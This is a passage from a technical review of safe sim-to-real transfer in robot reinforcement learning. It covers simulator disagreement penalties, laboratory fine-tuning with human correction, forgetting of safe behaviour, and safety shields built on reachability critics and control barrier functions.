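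A hazard missing from the simulators violates the second assumption. The proof measures ε by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real robot can reach a state that the simulators assign zero probability. The glass door missing from the simulated room is one example. The guarantee also limits only the expected cost, so individual runs can exceed the budget.

In practice, engineers choose κ so that the extra cost is about as large as the original one. As and colleagues recommend starting on the robot with the largest plausible value and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. They argue that the first deployment is already safe and that the real data are used only to improve performance. This is true if the initial κ is large enough, which engineers must judge from what they know about the simulator.

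### The experiments

On the race car, the cost was the car's kinetic energy when it hit an obstacle, plus 1 for each step outside the arena. The version with κ = 45 stayed within budget, reached the goal, and outscored ordinary domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot. On the Go1, a step cost 1 if any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can strike each other. This is a useful test of transfer because the robot measures its joint angles accurately, but it does not show that the robot would avoid people or furniture. The result was the same with a second learning algorithm.

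The researchers also ran RAMU, a robust method by Queeney and Benosman, on the Go1. Its policies followed the commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell in the others, while SPiDR's completed every trial. RAMU trains in a single simulator, and As and colleagues believe this explains most of the failures, rather than its treatment of risk. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against robust methods in general.

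In simulation, As and colleagues trained policies for six tasks and tested them under conditions missing from training, such as a longer pole or a more slippery floor. SPiDR stayed within the safety budget in all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomization and training in a single simulator exceeded it in every task. In the three tasks where the team varied the number of simulators, eight were enough to compute the disagreement term, and using up to 32 barely lengthened training. Training took less than an hour on one graphics card.

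These experiments are the researchers' best answer to the main objection. For the simulated car, the training model left out the forces between tyres and ground, while the test model included them, so no choice of training parameters could reproduce the test car exactly. SPiDR still stayed within budget. The method can therefore tolerate some errors outside the set, as long as they occur where the simulators' predictions already differ. In a simulated cart-pole task, for example, the predictions differed most when the pole was almost upright, where any small error matters.

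The researchers also tried two simpler remedies. Widening the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary domain randomization safe in simulation. Training with a stricter cost budget lowered the cost on the real car, but not enough. With a budget of zero, the algorithm failed to find a policy that met the budget even in training. The researchers argue that a stricter budget requires the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR requires it only where the simulators disagree, so they expect SPiDR to lose less performance. They concede that SPiDR can still avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. If no policy keeps the increased cost within budget, the remaining options are a better simulator or careful learning on the robot.

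### Weighting the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, is a compromise between the overall average and the single worst case. He and colleagues applied it to runs, but engineers can also apply it to whole simulators. The policy in the earlier example touches something in half of its crossings in two out of 100 simulators and never in the other 98. Its average contact rate is 1 per cent over all simulators, 10 per cent over the worst ten and 50 per cent over the worst two. The policy therefore meets a limit of 1 per cent only if the average covers all the simulators.

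One absurd simulator has less influence on CVaR than on a robust constraint, and engineers can give unlikely conditions a low probability instead of deciding whether to include them. But CVaR gives a weaker guarantee. If the worst ten simulators must average no more than 1 per cent, one of them can still reach 10 per cent while the other nine have no contacts, and the real floor may resemble that one. Estimates also become less reliable as CVaR averages a smaller share of the outcomes, because fewer runs contribute to them. Like a robust constraint, CVaR does not account for conditions that never occur in training.

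### Adjusting caution at run time

A robot that can learn which floor it is on does not need to prepare for every possible floor. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) uses this idea to recover some of the performance lost to caution. As in Rapid Motor Adaptation, a network compresses recent experience into a short vector describing the present environment, called the latent context. A second network predicts the full distribution of future costs instead of only their average.

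At first the estimate of the context is poor, so the system judges actions by the upper tail of that distribution. As observations accumulate, it includes more of the distribution and the policy becomes less cautious. Han and Feng bound the cost of the policy without this extra caution:

C_real ≤ d + L·ε(N)

Here ε(N) is the expected error in the context after N observed steps, and L is again the limit on how fast the cost can change. The policy is safe in expectation if the extra caution reduces the cost by at least L·ε(N). The researchers estimate these quantities in simulation beforehand and use them to set the level of caution for each N.

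Their proof requires the real environment to lie within the randomized range, so the main objection applies here too. The proof also shows only that a suitable level of caution exists after some minimum number of observations. Unless that number is zero, the guarantee does not cover the start of deployment, when the robot has the least information about its surroundings.

Han and Feng tested the method only in simulation. In one task, a robot moved to a goal among hazards, and in the other, a self-driving car followed a human driver. "Deployment" meant 64 new simulated environments, some outside the training range.

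| Training method | Navigation reward | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Driving reward | Driving cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomization | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| Adversarial observations | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Latent context | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |

The latent-context method was the only one that stayed within both limits. Its advantage over SPiDR in reward is uncertain because the results varied widely between runs, especially in driving. SPiDR slightly exceeded the limit in navigation, a task where As and colleagues had found it safe. This shows that SPiDR's safety depends on the set-up, but it does not refute the earlier result, because the two teams used different learning algorithms and test conditions.

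The latent-context method earned 46 per cent less navigation reward than the single-simulator policy, and SPiDR earned 53 per cent less. Han and Feng consider this an expected result of avoiding hazards, and report that SPiDR sometimes avoided hazards by stopping. Their own method assumes that the environment stays the same during deployment. If a dry road suddenly turned icy, the system would need a separate way to detect the change and become cautious again.

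### Vision-language-action models

Constraints are harder to define for vision-language-action models, because one model may have to handle many tasks and unfamiliar objects. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) modelled safety requirements as costs, deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour, and then trained the model under cost limits. They tested it on long tasks in which a mobile robot moves around and handles objects. According to Papernotes' summary of the work, the cost of safety violations fell by 83.58 per cent and task performance improved slightly.

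Researchers disagree about how strict such training is. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, contrasts SafeVLA's constraints with penalties added afterwards. *VLSA* (2025), which presents a safety filter for these models, objects that reinforcement learning typically treats safety as a soft objective and that retraining is expensive. Both are partly right, because the budget is explicit but training usually enforces it through an adjustable penalty, and only on average. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) reports that this leaves some violations or makes policies too cautious. Its method pursues reward only where a learned safety critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and trains for recovery elsewhere. On five benchmarks, its safety costs were on average 57 per cent lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

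Few studies have tested on physical robots whether safety constraints trained in simulation hold. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, found that researchers had mostly evaluated reinforcement learning for these models in simulation, because it needs many samples and exploration on real robots is dangerous. *SafeDojo* is one of the few direct comparisons on hardware. It trained a model inside a learned video simulator, which predicts future camera images and the probability of contact. All the collision examples came from simulation. For the real robot, *SafeDojo* added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

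They first compared several methods on simulated tasks with obstacles near the target object.

| Method | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| Same model with the VLSA filter | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% |

SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA came from completing more tasks. With either method, about 17 per cent of the completed runs included a collision. When the obstacles stood farther away but in the arm's path, an arrangement not used in training, the two methods were almost equal, completing 49.6 and 49.5 per cent of runs without a collision.

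The team then ran all the methods on real Franka arms in five tasks. On average, *SafeDojo* completed 76 per cent of its runs and completed 70 per cent without a collision, the best results of any method. Safety training in simulation can therefore be useful on hardware, but at least 6 per cent of these real runs still included a collision. The team advises caution because it ran few trials. The real tasks also differed from the simulated ones, so comparing the two sets of results does not measure the gap in safety between simulation and hardware.

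The model's predicted cost during training was about half the budget, but the authors acknowledge that this does not show that the robot meets the original constraint in deployment. The prediction also reflects only whether contact occurs, not how hard it is, so a light brush against a cup counts the same as a blow that knocks it off the table.

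## Why is there a laboratory stage, and how is a policy fine-tuned in it?

Simulation can show which of several policies is best without showing how often each will cause harm. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of robot arms, compared three policies in matching simulated and physical scenes, with 30 runs per policy in each of four settings. A Franka arm worked among clutter or opened a drawer. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for rates of safety violations. The mistakes seen in simulation did also occur on the real arm. In both, one policy opened the drawer only after knocking an object over. Twelve pairs of rates are too few for a precise correlation, but they give engineers a good reason to measure violations on hardware.

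Deployment would also provide that measurement, but it would put people nearby at risk. A laboratory has real motors, floors and sensors, and engineers can limit the harm by padding the floor, capping the robot's speed, keeping bystanders out and having someone ready at the stop button. Software can add further limits. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), which moves policies from reconstructed scenes to real robots, a program checks the camera calibration and blocks any command that exceeds the action limits or leaves a safe workspace.

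Laboratory instruments can also measure things that the robot cannot. For example, a force sensor under the sofa can register a light touch that the robot's own sensors miss. Engineers can also repeat a test in nearly the same surroundings. They can put the table back on its marks, change only the lamp and run the same policy again. If the robot now hits the table, the lamp is the likely cause. They can then add a rug, and later a person walking across the room.

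Hsu and colleagues compare the laboratory stage to car makers' test tracks and to the warehouses where Boston Dynamics tests its four-legged robots. Laboratory training rarely replaces simulation. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, learning a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which is too many for hardware. Most projects therefore use the laboratory to refine a policy that already works in simulation.

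### Forms of the laboratory stage

Each kind of laboratory exposes some parts of the reality gap and leaves out others.

| Setting | What it can expose | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Second simulator | Reliance on quirks of the first physics engine | Errors that both simulators share |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | Delays and faults in the real electronics | Errors in the parts that remain simulated |
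| Tether or gantry | Real joints, motors and foot contact | Balance without support, and the effects of a fall |
| Motion-capture room | Precise differences between simulated and real motion | Errors in the robot's own position estimate |
| Mock home | Real light, materials and furniture | Other layouts, and how residents behave |
| Test track | Braking and steering at full speed | Rare events in ordinary traffic |

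A second simulator is the cheapest option, because crashes in it do no damage. In *Humanoid Whole-Body Locomotion on Narrow Terrain via Dynamic Balance and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a full-sized humanoid in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and tested the policy in another, MuJoCo. They write that switching simulators often lowers performance, so they gave the robot more conservative commands in MuJoCo. This makes the test easier to pass and less informative about fast walking. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) also used MuJoCo in place of a real robot, but ran it in real time so that the policy had to meet the same computing deadlines as on hardware.

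A hardware-in-the-loop rig connects part of the real robot to a simulation of the rest. For example, the robot's own computer may send commands over its real cables to a simulated body. Late or lost messages then have realistic effects, but the floor is still simulated.

In a motion-capture room, external cameras track the robot's position. If the policy receives these positions, as in the drone flights by Tan and colleagues, the test leaves out errors in the robot's own sensing.

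A laboratory can also resemble the simulator too closely. He and colleagues arranged their laboratory like the simulated arena, so an unfamiliar layout cannot explain the higher collision rate on their real robot. However, this also meant that the trials did not test how the robot would cope with a new layout.

### Refitting the simulator with laboratory data

Engineers can use laboratory data to correct the simulator and retrain the policy there, as Kaufmann and colleagues did with the racing drone Swift, or they can update the policy directly on the robot. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, took the first route with the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 metres tall. They wanted it to copy athletic movements such as kicks and jumps, and proceeded in five steps:

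1. They trained policies in simulation to follow movements taken from videos of people.
2. They ran these policies on the real robot and recorded its motion with motion capture and onboard sensors.
3. They placed the simulated robot in a recorded state and applied the recorded action plus a correction from a neural network. The network earned reward when the simulated robot's next state matched the recorded one, and lost reward for large corrections.
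4. They froze the network, added it to the simulator and trained the policies further.
5. They ran the new policies on the robot without the correction network.

In symbols, the corrected simulator computes

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ + Δ(sₜ, aₜ))

where f is the original simulator and Δ is the learned correction. For the slippery floor in the earlier example, Δ would shorten each simulated 10-centimetre step to 7 centimetres. A policy that trains in this simulator learns to command longer steps. The real floor shortens them in the same way, so the robot does not need Δ.

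Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded clips, but the movements quickly overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The team settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints, where the G1 has a mechanical linkage that is hard to model.

After refinement, the real robot's average error in body position fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres for a kick and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a celebration that involves balancing on one leg. The second result is more informative because the correction network had not trained on that movement. The hardware comparison included only the policies before and after refinement, so a simpler refit might have worked as well. It also did not measure how often the robot fell or hit something.

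Gao and colleagues compared more methods by using a second simulator in place of the real robot. They replayed recorded actions in the training simulator and measured how far the body had drifted after one second. The error was 80.8 millimetres without correction, 77.6 after system identification and 37.9 with *ASAP*. But after a quarter of a second, all three errors were between 19 and 20 millimetres, so a short replay would not have shown the benefit of *ASAP*.

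They also tried a residual model that corrects the simulator's predicted state instead of the action. Policies refined with it completed only two thirds of the hardest movements in the second simulator, while the original policies completed all of them. The residual model had overfitted its data, and its errors grew over time. Refitting can therefore make a policy worse, so it is worth keeping the original and testing both.

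### Learning directly on the robot

Some tasks are so hard to simulate that researchers train on the robot from the start. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learns assembly tasks this way, such as threading a flexible belt over two pulleys. Several later fine-tuning methods build on HIL-SERL.

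For each task, an operator first steers the arm manually for about five minutes to collect camera images of success and failure. A network learns to distinguish the two, and its output serves as the reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, after which the robot begins to practise. Whenever the robot gets stuck or is heading toward failure, the operator briefly takes over with a 3D mouse.

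The system stores the robot's own attempts in one collection and the demonstrations in another. Corrections go into both. Each training update draws half its examples from each collection, so a small number of human actions keeps a large influence even after hours of practice. Old data remain useful, which matters when every new example takes robot time.

The researchers compared HIL-SERL with a method that imitates a similar amount of human data, and ran each policy 100 times per task.

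| Task | Robot time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a USB cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB connector | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% |
| Threading a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% |

A policy that fails in 3 per cent of attempts would still succeed 100 times in a row about once in twenty tests, so these results don't rule out occasional failures.

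Human corrections were essential for some of these tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the system inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of attempts and never fitted the dashboard panel. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed at every task the team tried. The share of time under human control fell to zero by the end of training in the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plotted it.

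The arm's low-level controller limited its movements during contact so the policy could explore with random actions. The researchers report that training did not damage the delicate computer parts and that the assembled computer started up. They do not count how often the operator prevented damage, so the results don't show how safe the robot would have been without the operator.

### Fine-tuning an existing policy

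Recent methods combine human corrections with a policy that has already learned most of the task. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists ConRFT and HAPO as examples for vision-language-action models. Other systems freeze the old policy and train a small one to adjust its commands:

a = a_base + a_residual

*Res-HIL* (2026) starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations. With the same training budget, it succeeded in 100, 64 and 50 per cent of attempts at three insertion tasks, compared with 90, 30 and 10 per cent for HIL-SERL. On two cable tasks it succeeded in 66 and 92 per cent of attempts, while HIL-SERL never succeeded. With more training, HIL-SERL largely caught up on the insertion tasks, where its successful attempts were the fastest, but it still could not do the cable tasks.

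*HiL-ResRL* (2026) reports success rates above 90 per cent on three tasks after 40 to 90 minutes of training. On its measure of unsafe behaviour during training, the robot scored 15 without human help and 2 with it. The teams that developed the newer methods made these comparisons themselves. Success rates during training can also be misleading, because they may include attempts that a person rescued. *ReF-HIL* (2026) avoids this by testing its final policies without human help.

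A walking robot is harder to correct by hand, because it can fall before a person reacts. Most teams suspend humanoids from a fixed gantry, which restricts where they can walk and often drags them off balance. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the gantry with a robot arm. Four elastic ropes connect the arm to the shoulders of ToddlerBot, a 56-centimetre-tall humanoid that walks on a treadmill. The arm follows ToddlerBot's horizontal movements while holding it upright. As training proceeds, the arm sinks by 2 centimetres and supports less of its weight.

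The policy had trained in many randomized simulators with a short vector z that describes the physics, much as in Rapid Motor Adaptation. On the real robot, the researchers kept the policy's weights fixed and adjusted only z. They based the reward on the treadmill's speed because the robot could not measure its own speed well. After 20 minutes, ToddlerBot walked about twice as fast as before. It still wore the ropes in the tests comparing versions of the method, so those results do not show how well it would walk unaided.

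Daneshmand and colleagues fine-tuned a four-legged Unitree Go2 with low-rank adaptation, a technique from language models. It leaves each layer's weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

h = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the layer's input and h is its output before the next processing step. With a rank of 1, the lowest the method allows, B is a single column and A is a single row. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but its rank-1 correction has only 512.

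The average reward for a forward jump rose from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes on the real robot. When the team updated all the weights instead, the reward levelled off near −15. The researchers also counted falls and crashes during training and averaged the counts over four runs.

| Training method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no protection | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| All weights, with a recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
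| Low-rank correction, with a recovery policy | 0 | 2.0 |

The recovery policy takes over when the robot tilts too far. The paper does not specify whether these counts come from the real robot or from MuJoCo, and its text gives different numbers for the jump.

### Resets, wear and scarce data

A simulated attempt can be restarted with a keypress, but on hardware someone has to put the belt back on the table or the robot back on its feet. Automation can do some of this work. The arm in *Robot Trains Robot* detects a failure when the humanoid leans too far or pulls hard on the ropes, then lifts the humanoid and restarts the training. Gao and colleagues trained a separate walking policy that kept the G1 balanced between movements, so nobody had to reset it by hand.

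Some failures still require a person to step in, for example when the robot breaks a glass or pushes an object out of reach. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned policies on a Franka arm for three tasks, including pushing fragile objects. Their system predicts such failures a few steps ahead and switches to a recovery policy. On average, it reduced these failures by 73.1 per cent and raised performance by 11.3 per cent. The team trained the prediction network partly on recordings of failures, which it had to collect first.

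Wear also affects which robots researchers use. Hu and colleagues chose ToddlerBot partly because it is too light to do much damage and its motors can run for more than an hour without overheating. They argue that the method would extend to full-sized humanoids, since industrial arms can lift up to 600 kilograms. But a heavier humanoid would put larger forces on its joints, the ropes and the floor.

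Because data are scarce, many of these methods restrict what training can change. *ASAP* corrected only the ankles, *Robot Trains Robot* adjusted only z, and *SLowRL* allowed only a rank-1 correction per layer. These restrictions save robot time but prevent the methods from correcting some errors, such as a weak knee when only the ankles can be corrected. Daneshmand and colleagues tested only on flat ground and expect that stairs or debris may require a higher rank.

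### Can fine-tuning erase caution?

A policy network uses the same weights in many situations, so training it for one situation can change its behaviour in others. Suppose a robot learned in simulation to stop at the top of a staircase, and is then fine-tuned with a reward for walking faster in a laboratory that has no stairs. If fine-tuning changes the weights that made it stop, the robot may walk off a staircase after deployment, and no laboratory run could have revealed the problem.

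*Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that performance can drop substantially at the start of fine-tuning, even on the task being practised. Its method keeps the value function from simulation, a network that estimates the future return from each state, and uses it to guide exploration on the robot. This retains some of what the policy learned in simulation, but the value function also contains the simulator's errors. Daneshmand and colleagues found that training failed to reach a good gait when they left their value function unchanged.

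*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) reports one of the few experiments that measured safety on a physical robot at different points in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Octo, a general-purpose robot model, to play air hockey and tested versions from successive points in training. All the demonstrations were safe, yet the model violated its safety limits more as training continued. When a separate layer converted its commands into safe ones, the violations stopped and its success rate improved during training. The experiment shows that safe training examples are not enough to produce a safe policy. It does not show that fine-tuning erases safe behavior learned in simulation, because Octo's starting policy did not come from a simulator.

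More direct evidence of forgetting comes from simulation. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a sequence of tasks with the same definition of safety. With CPO, a standard algorithm for constrained problems, safety violations rose sharply when the task changed from turning a tap to pressing a button. They rose again when the arm returned to the button task, which it had already practised.

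A method called Safe EWC avoided these peaks. Elastic weight consolidation, the technique behind it, adds a penalty to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (β/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

θᵢ is one of the network's weights, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the old behaviour depends on it. The penalty makes important weights expensive to change, while the others can adapt freely. β sets the balance, and a high value can stop the robot from learning the new task well. The researchers think that Safe EWC puts safety ahead of performance.

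*SLowRL* counts falls and *Failure-Aware RL* counts failures during training, but a robot can finish fine-tuning without a fall and still have a policy that is less careful than before. To check this, engineers would need to run the old and new policies in the same dangerous situations, including some that fine-tuning did not cover. Where a physical test is too risky, they can at least check in simulation whether the robot still stops at the stairs.

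### The laboratory has its own gap

The main objection to relying on a laboratory is that it is also a model of the world. Its floor and lamps are real, but they are not the floor and lamps of the homes where the robot will work. If M_lab is the laboratory and M_dep is the place of deployment, then

| V(π, M_sim) − V(π, M_dep) | ≤ | V(π, M_sim) − V(π, M_lab) | + | V(π, M_lab) − V(π, M_dep) |

where V is again the share of runs with a safety violation. Laboratory tests can estimate the first term on the right but give no value for the second.

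Fine-tuning can increase that second term. Suppose a policy touches furniture in 0.5 per cent of crossings in bright light and 10 per cent in dim light. The laboratory is always bright, but a home is dim 30 per cent of the time, so the contact rate in the home is 3.35 per cent. Fine-tuning then lowers the rate in bright light to 0.1 per cent but raises it in dim light to 15 per cent. The rate falls fivefold in the laboratory but rises to 4.57 per cent in the home.

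Lighting is a practical problem for methods like HIL-SERL. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *EvoHIL* that changes in a scene can mislead both the policy and the network that judges success. If that network mistakes a failure for a success, further training rewards the failure. Their system updates the judging network, then trains the policy on recorded images with altered lighting while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour. Training the policy this way needs no extra robot time. On six tasks under a controlled change of lighting, the system succeeded more often than the methods they compared it with. However, it does not prepare the robot for new furniture or people.

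Researchers can also reserve some conditions for testing, as Gao and colleagues did with the one-legged celebration. *MANIGUARD* changed the target objects and their positions, which usually worsened results in both simulation and reality. Luo and colleagues moved the motherboard during an insertion and forced the grippers open in other tasks. Their policies could recover, but the team presented these recoveries as examples, without success rates, and did not test the system in unstructured surroundings.

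The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends making the reality gap part of the safety argument. For example, a claim that an arm will not crush a cup might depend on the accuracy of the arm's force sensor and the stiffness of the cup. In the laboratory, engineers can vary both and state the range in which the claim held. If a customer then uses thinner cups, the engineers know to test again.

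## How does a shield stop unsafe actions, and when does it fail?

A shield runs on the robot alongside the policy, so it can stop unsafe actions that training and laboratory tests have missed. Hsu and colleagues built theirs for indoor navigation from two policies and a safety critic. The performance policy learns to reach the target and proposes an action at every step. The critic predicts how close to failure the robot will come if it takes that action and then does its best to stay safe. If the prediction crosses a threshold, the backup policy, which has learned only to stay safe, chooses the action instead:

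a = π_p(o) if Q(o, π_p(o)) ≤ v_thr, and a = π_b(o) otherwise

Here, o is the observation, π_p the performance policy, π_b the backup policy, Q the critic's prediction and v_thr the threshold. Both policies set a forward speed and a turning rate ten times a second. The performance policy moves the robot at 0.5 to 1 metre per second, and the backup policy at 0.2 to 0.5.

The two policies learn together in simulation. At first the backup policy chooses many or all of the actions, and the shield is off because its critic is still inaccurate. As training continues, the performance policy gets more control and the shield is on more often. When the shield overrides an action, the backup policy learns from the action the robot took, while the performance policy learns as if its own proposal had led to the result. This discourages the performance policy from proposing the unsafe action again.

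### The safety Bellman equation

The critic uses a safety margin function g(s) to measure how close each state s is to failure. The function is negative when the robot is safe and zero or positive in the failure set. In the furnished room, g can be minus the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, so g = −0.5 means the robot is half a metre away from it.

For safety, only the worst moment of a run counts, not the sum over all its steps. The critic therefore learns from the discounted safety Bellman equation, which comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid failure:

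Q(oₜ, aₜ) = (1 − γ)·g(sₜ) + γ·max{ g(sₜ), min over a of Q(oₜ₊₁, a) }

- g(sₜ) is the margin at the present step.
- The minimum is the value of the safest next action. It describes the closest approach to failure that the robot can't avoid from the next step onwards.
- The maximum keeps whichever is worse, the present margin or that future approach.
- γ, the discount factor, sets how much the future counts compared with the present margin.

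With γ = 1, the first term disappears and Q is the closest approach over the whole future. A positive Q then means the robot will enter the failure set however safely it acts after this step.

Suppose the robot is half a metre from the table, so g = −0.5. After the proposed action, the best it can do is pass 8 centimetres from the table, so the best future value is −0.08. With a threshold of −0.10, the shield should step in whenever the robot would come closer than 10 centimetres.

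| Discount factor | Critic's value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × (−0.08) = −0.164 | action passes |
| 0.99 | 0.01 × (−0.5) + 0.99 × (−0.08) = −0.084 | backup policy takes over |

With the lower discount factor, the present clearance hides the coming approach. The effect grows with distance in time. If the margin stays at −0.5 for k steps before the value becomes −0.08, the equation gives

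Q = −0.5 + 0.42·γᵏ

At ten steps per second, a critic with γ = 0.99 triggers an override at most 4 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead, while one with γ = 0.999 does so up to 48 steps (4.8 seconds) ahead.

A low discount factor γ makes the critic easier to learn because each update passes on at most a fraction γ of any error in the next step's value. If every round of updates covered all states exactly, ten rounds would shrink an error to at most 11 per cent of its size with γ = 0.8, but might leave 90 per cent of it with γ = 0.99. With γ = 1, the error might not shrink at all. Hsu and colleagues therefore start at 0.8 and raise the factor towards 1 during training.

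### Critics trained on yes-or-no labels

Two earlier methods, SQRL and Recovery RL, train the critic on a label I(s) that is 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise:

Q(oₜ, aₜ) = I(sₜ) + γ·(1 − I(sₜ))·min over a of Q(oₜ₊₁, a)

Without discounting, this value would be the probability of a future failure, but discounting makes it also depend on when the failure happens. A collision that is certain to happen in ten steps has a value of 0.11 if γ = 0.8 and 0.90 if γ = 0.99, so a threshold that suits one discount factor is wrong for another.

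The label is also 0 whether the robot passes a centimetre from the table or a metre away. A critic trained on labels can therefore learn about danger only from collisions, while one trained on distances also learns from near misses. In Hsu and colleagues' plots of the learned values, the label-trained critics marked only thin strips around obstacles as unsafe, which left the robot little room to turn away. Their distance-trained critic marked wider strips, and the robot had fewer collisions.

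The distance method requires a margin function during training, which measures how close the robot is to failure. A simulator can supply exact distances, but in a real room someone has to measure them. For some failures, such as spilling a drink, it is easier to tell whether the failure happened than how close the robot came to it. The critic's value is a distance, so engineers can't tell from it how often the robot will collide.

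### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often build safety filters without a learned critic. A control barrier function, h(s), is a formula that is positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(s)

where α is a positive constant. Near the edge of the safe set, h is close to zero and may hardly fall any further, so the robot never crosses the edge. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action. It therefore adjusts the robot's motion gradually, while a shield switches abruptly from one policy to another.

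To calculate dh/dt, the filter needs a model of how each action changes the state. Suppose h is the distance to the table and α is 3 per second. The robot may then approach at 1.5 metres per second when it is 50 centimetres away, but at only 0.3 when it is 10 centimetres away. To slow down in time, it must at first brake at 4.5 metres per second squared. If the model assumes a friction coefficient of 0.6, it predicts that the robot can brake at up to 5.9. If the coefficient is really 0.2, the robot can brake at only 2.0, so it needs 57 centimetres to stop and hits the table.

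*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) describes further limits. No general method exists for finding h, so engineers often design it by hand for each system. The guarantee also has limited robustness to disturbances and can be lost when the motors reach their limits. A learned critic removes the need to find a formula, but it still depends on a model of the dynamics, because it learns in a simulator.

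### A shield trained in the wrong simulator

A critic trained in an inaccurate simulator predicts the simulated robot's closest approach, which can differ from the real robot's. In the earlier braking example, the simulated robot stops within 8.5 centimetres, so a shield with a threshold of −0.10 would trigger a stop 18.5 centimetres from the table. The real robot, on a slippery floor and with slow brakes, needs 27 centimetres to stop, so the override comes too late even though the shield works as designed.

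The shield may also make the same mistake as the policy it supervises, because both learned from the same simulated images and physics. If the simulation leaves out a glass door that is in the real room, neither has learned to avoid it.

A stricter threshold leaves more room for error. At −0.20, the shield would trigger the stop at 28.5 centimetres, just early enough. But earlier overrides give more control to the backup policy, which also makes mistakes. In one simulated room with realistic furniture, Hsu and colleagues set the threshold at −0.15. The robot avoided the first obstacle, but the backup policy then steered it away from the target and towards a wall, where it got stuck. They attribute this failure to imperfect training. The speed limits probably made escape harder, since this backup policy could not stop or reverse.

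In one of the ten real rooms, the backup policy kept steering the robot away from the centre. With a threshold of −0.10, the robot never reached its target in three trials, though it didn't collide. The researchers suspect that a cluttered group of desks in the camera image triggered the backup policy. When they changed the threshold to −0.05, the robot reached the target. They suggest that future shields adjust the threshold to each new place.

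### Training against the worst error

One way to prepare a shield for an inaccurate simulator is to include the inaccuracy in the safety problem. *ISAACS* adds a disturbance d to the simulated motion, which stands for modelling errors and outside forces up to a chosen limit. With the sign convention used here, the value of a state becomes

V(s) = min over a of max over d of max{ g(s), V(f(s, a, d)) }

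where f gives the next state. The robot chooses the action that keeps it furthest from failure, and an adversary then chooses the most harmful disturbance. V is therefore the closest approach that the robot can guarantee whatever the adversary does.

For a very simple system, a computer can solve this equation on a grid of states. The researchers did so for a simulated car with five state variables, using about 91 million grid cells. An equally fine grid for a four-legged robot with 36 state variables would have about 10⁵⁷ cells. *ISAACS* therefore trains three neural networks: a critic, a safety policy and an adversary. Training also uses strong adversaries from earlier stages to keep the safety policy from adapting to a single opponent.

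The researchers used the grid solution to check the networks on the car. The critic wrongly classified a state as safe in 1.4 per cent of cases and as unsafe in 20.4 per cent. The researchers then compared three ways of deciding whether to allow an action. They started the car from 395 states in which the learned safety policy could keep it safe but the ordinary driving policy would fail, and applied the worst disturbance from the grid solution.

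| Check before each action | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| Critic's value, with no margin | 94% |
| One simulated future with the learned adversary | 99% |
| All disturbances within the limit, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

The check against all disturbances calculates the whole region the car could reach and blocks the action if any part of that region overlaps an obstacle. The researchers prove that, once an action passes a check H steps ahead, the filter can keep the system safe for at least H + 1 steps. For a longer guarantee, the car must also be able to reach a state where it can stay safe indefinitely.

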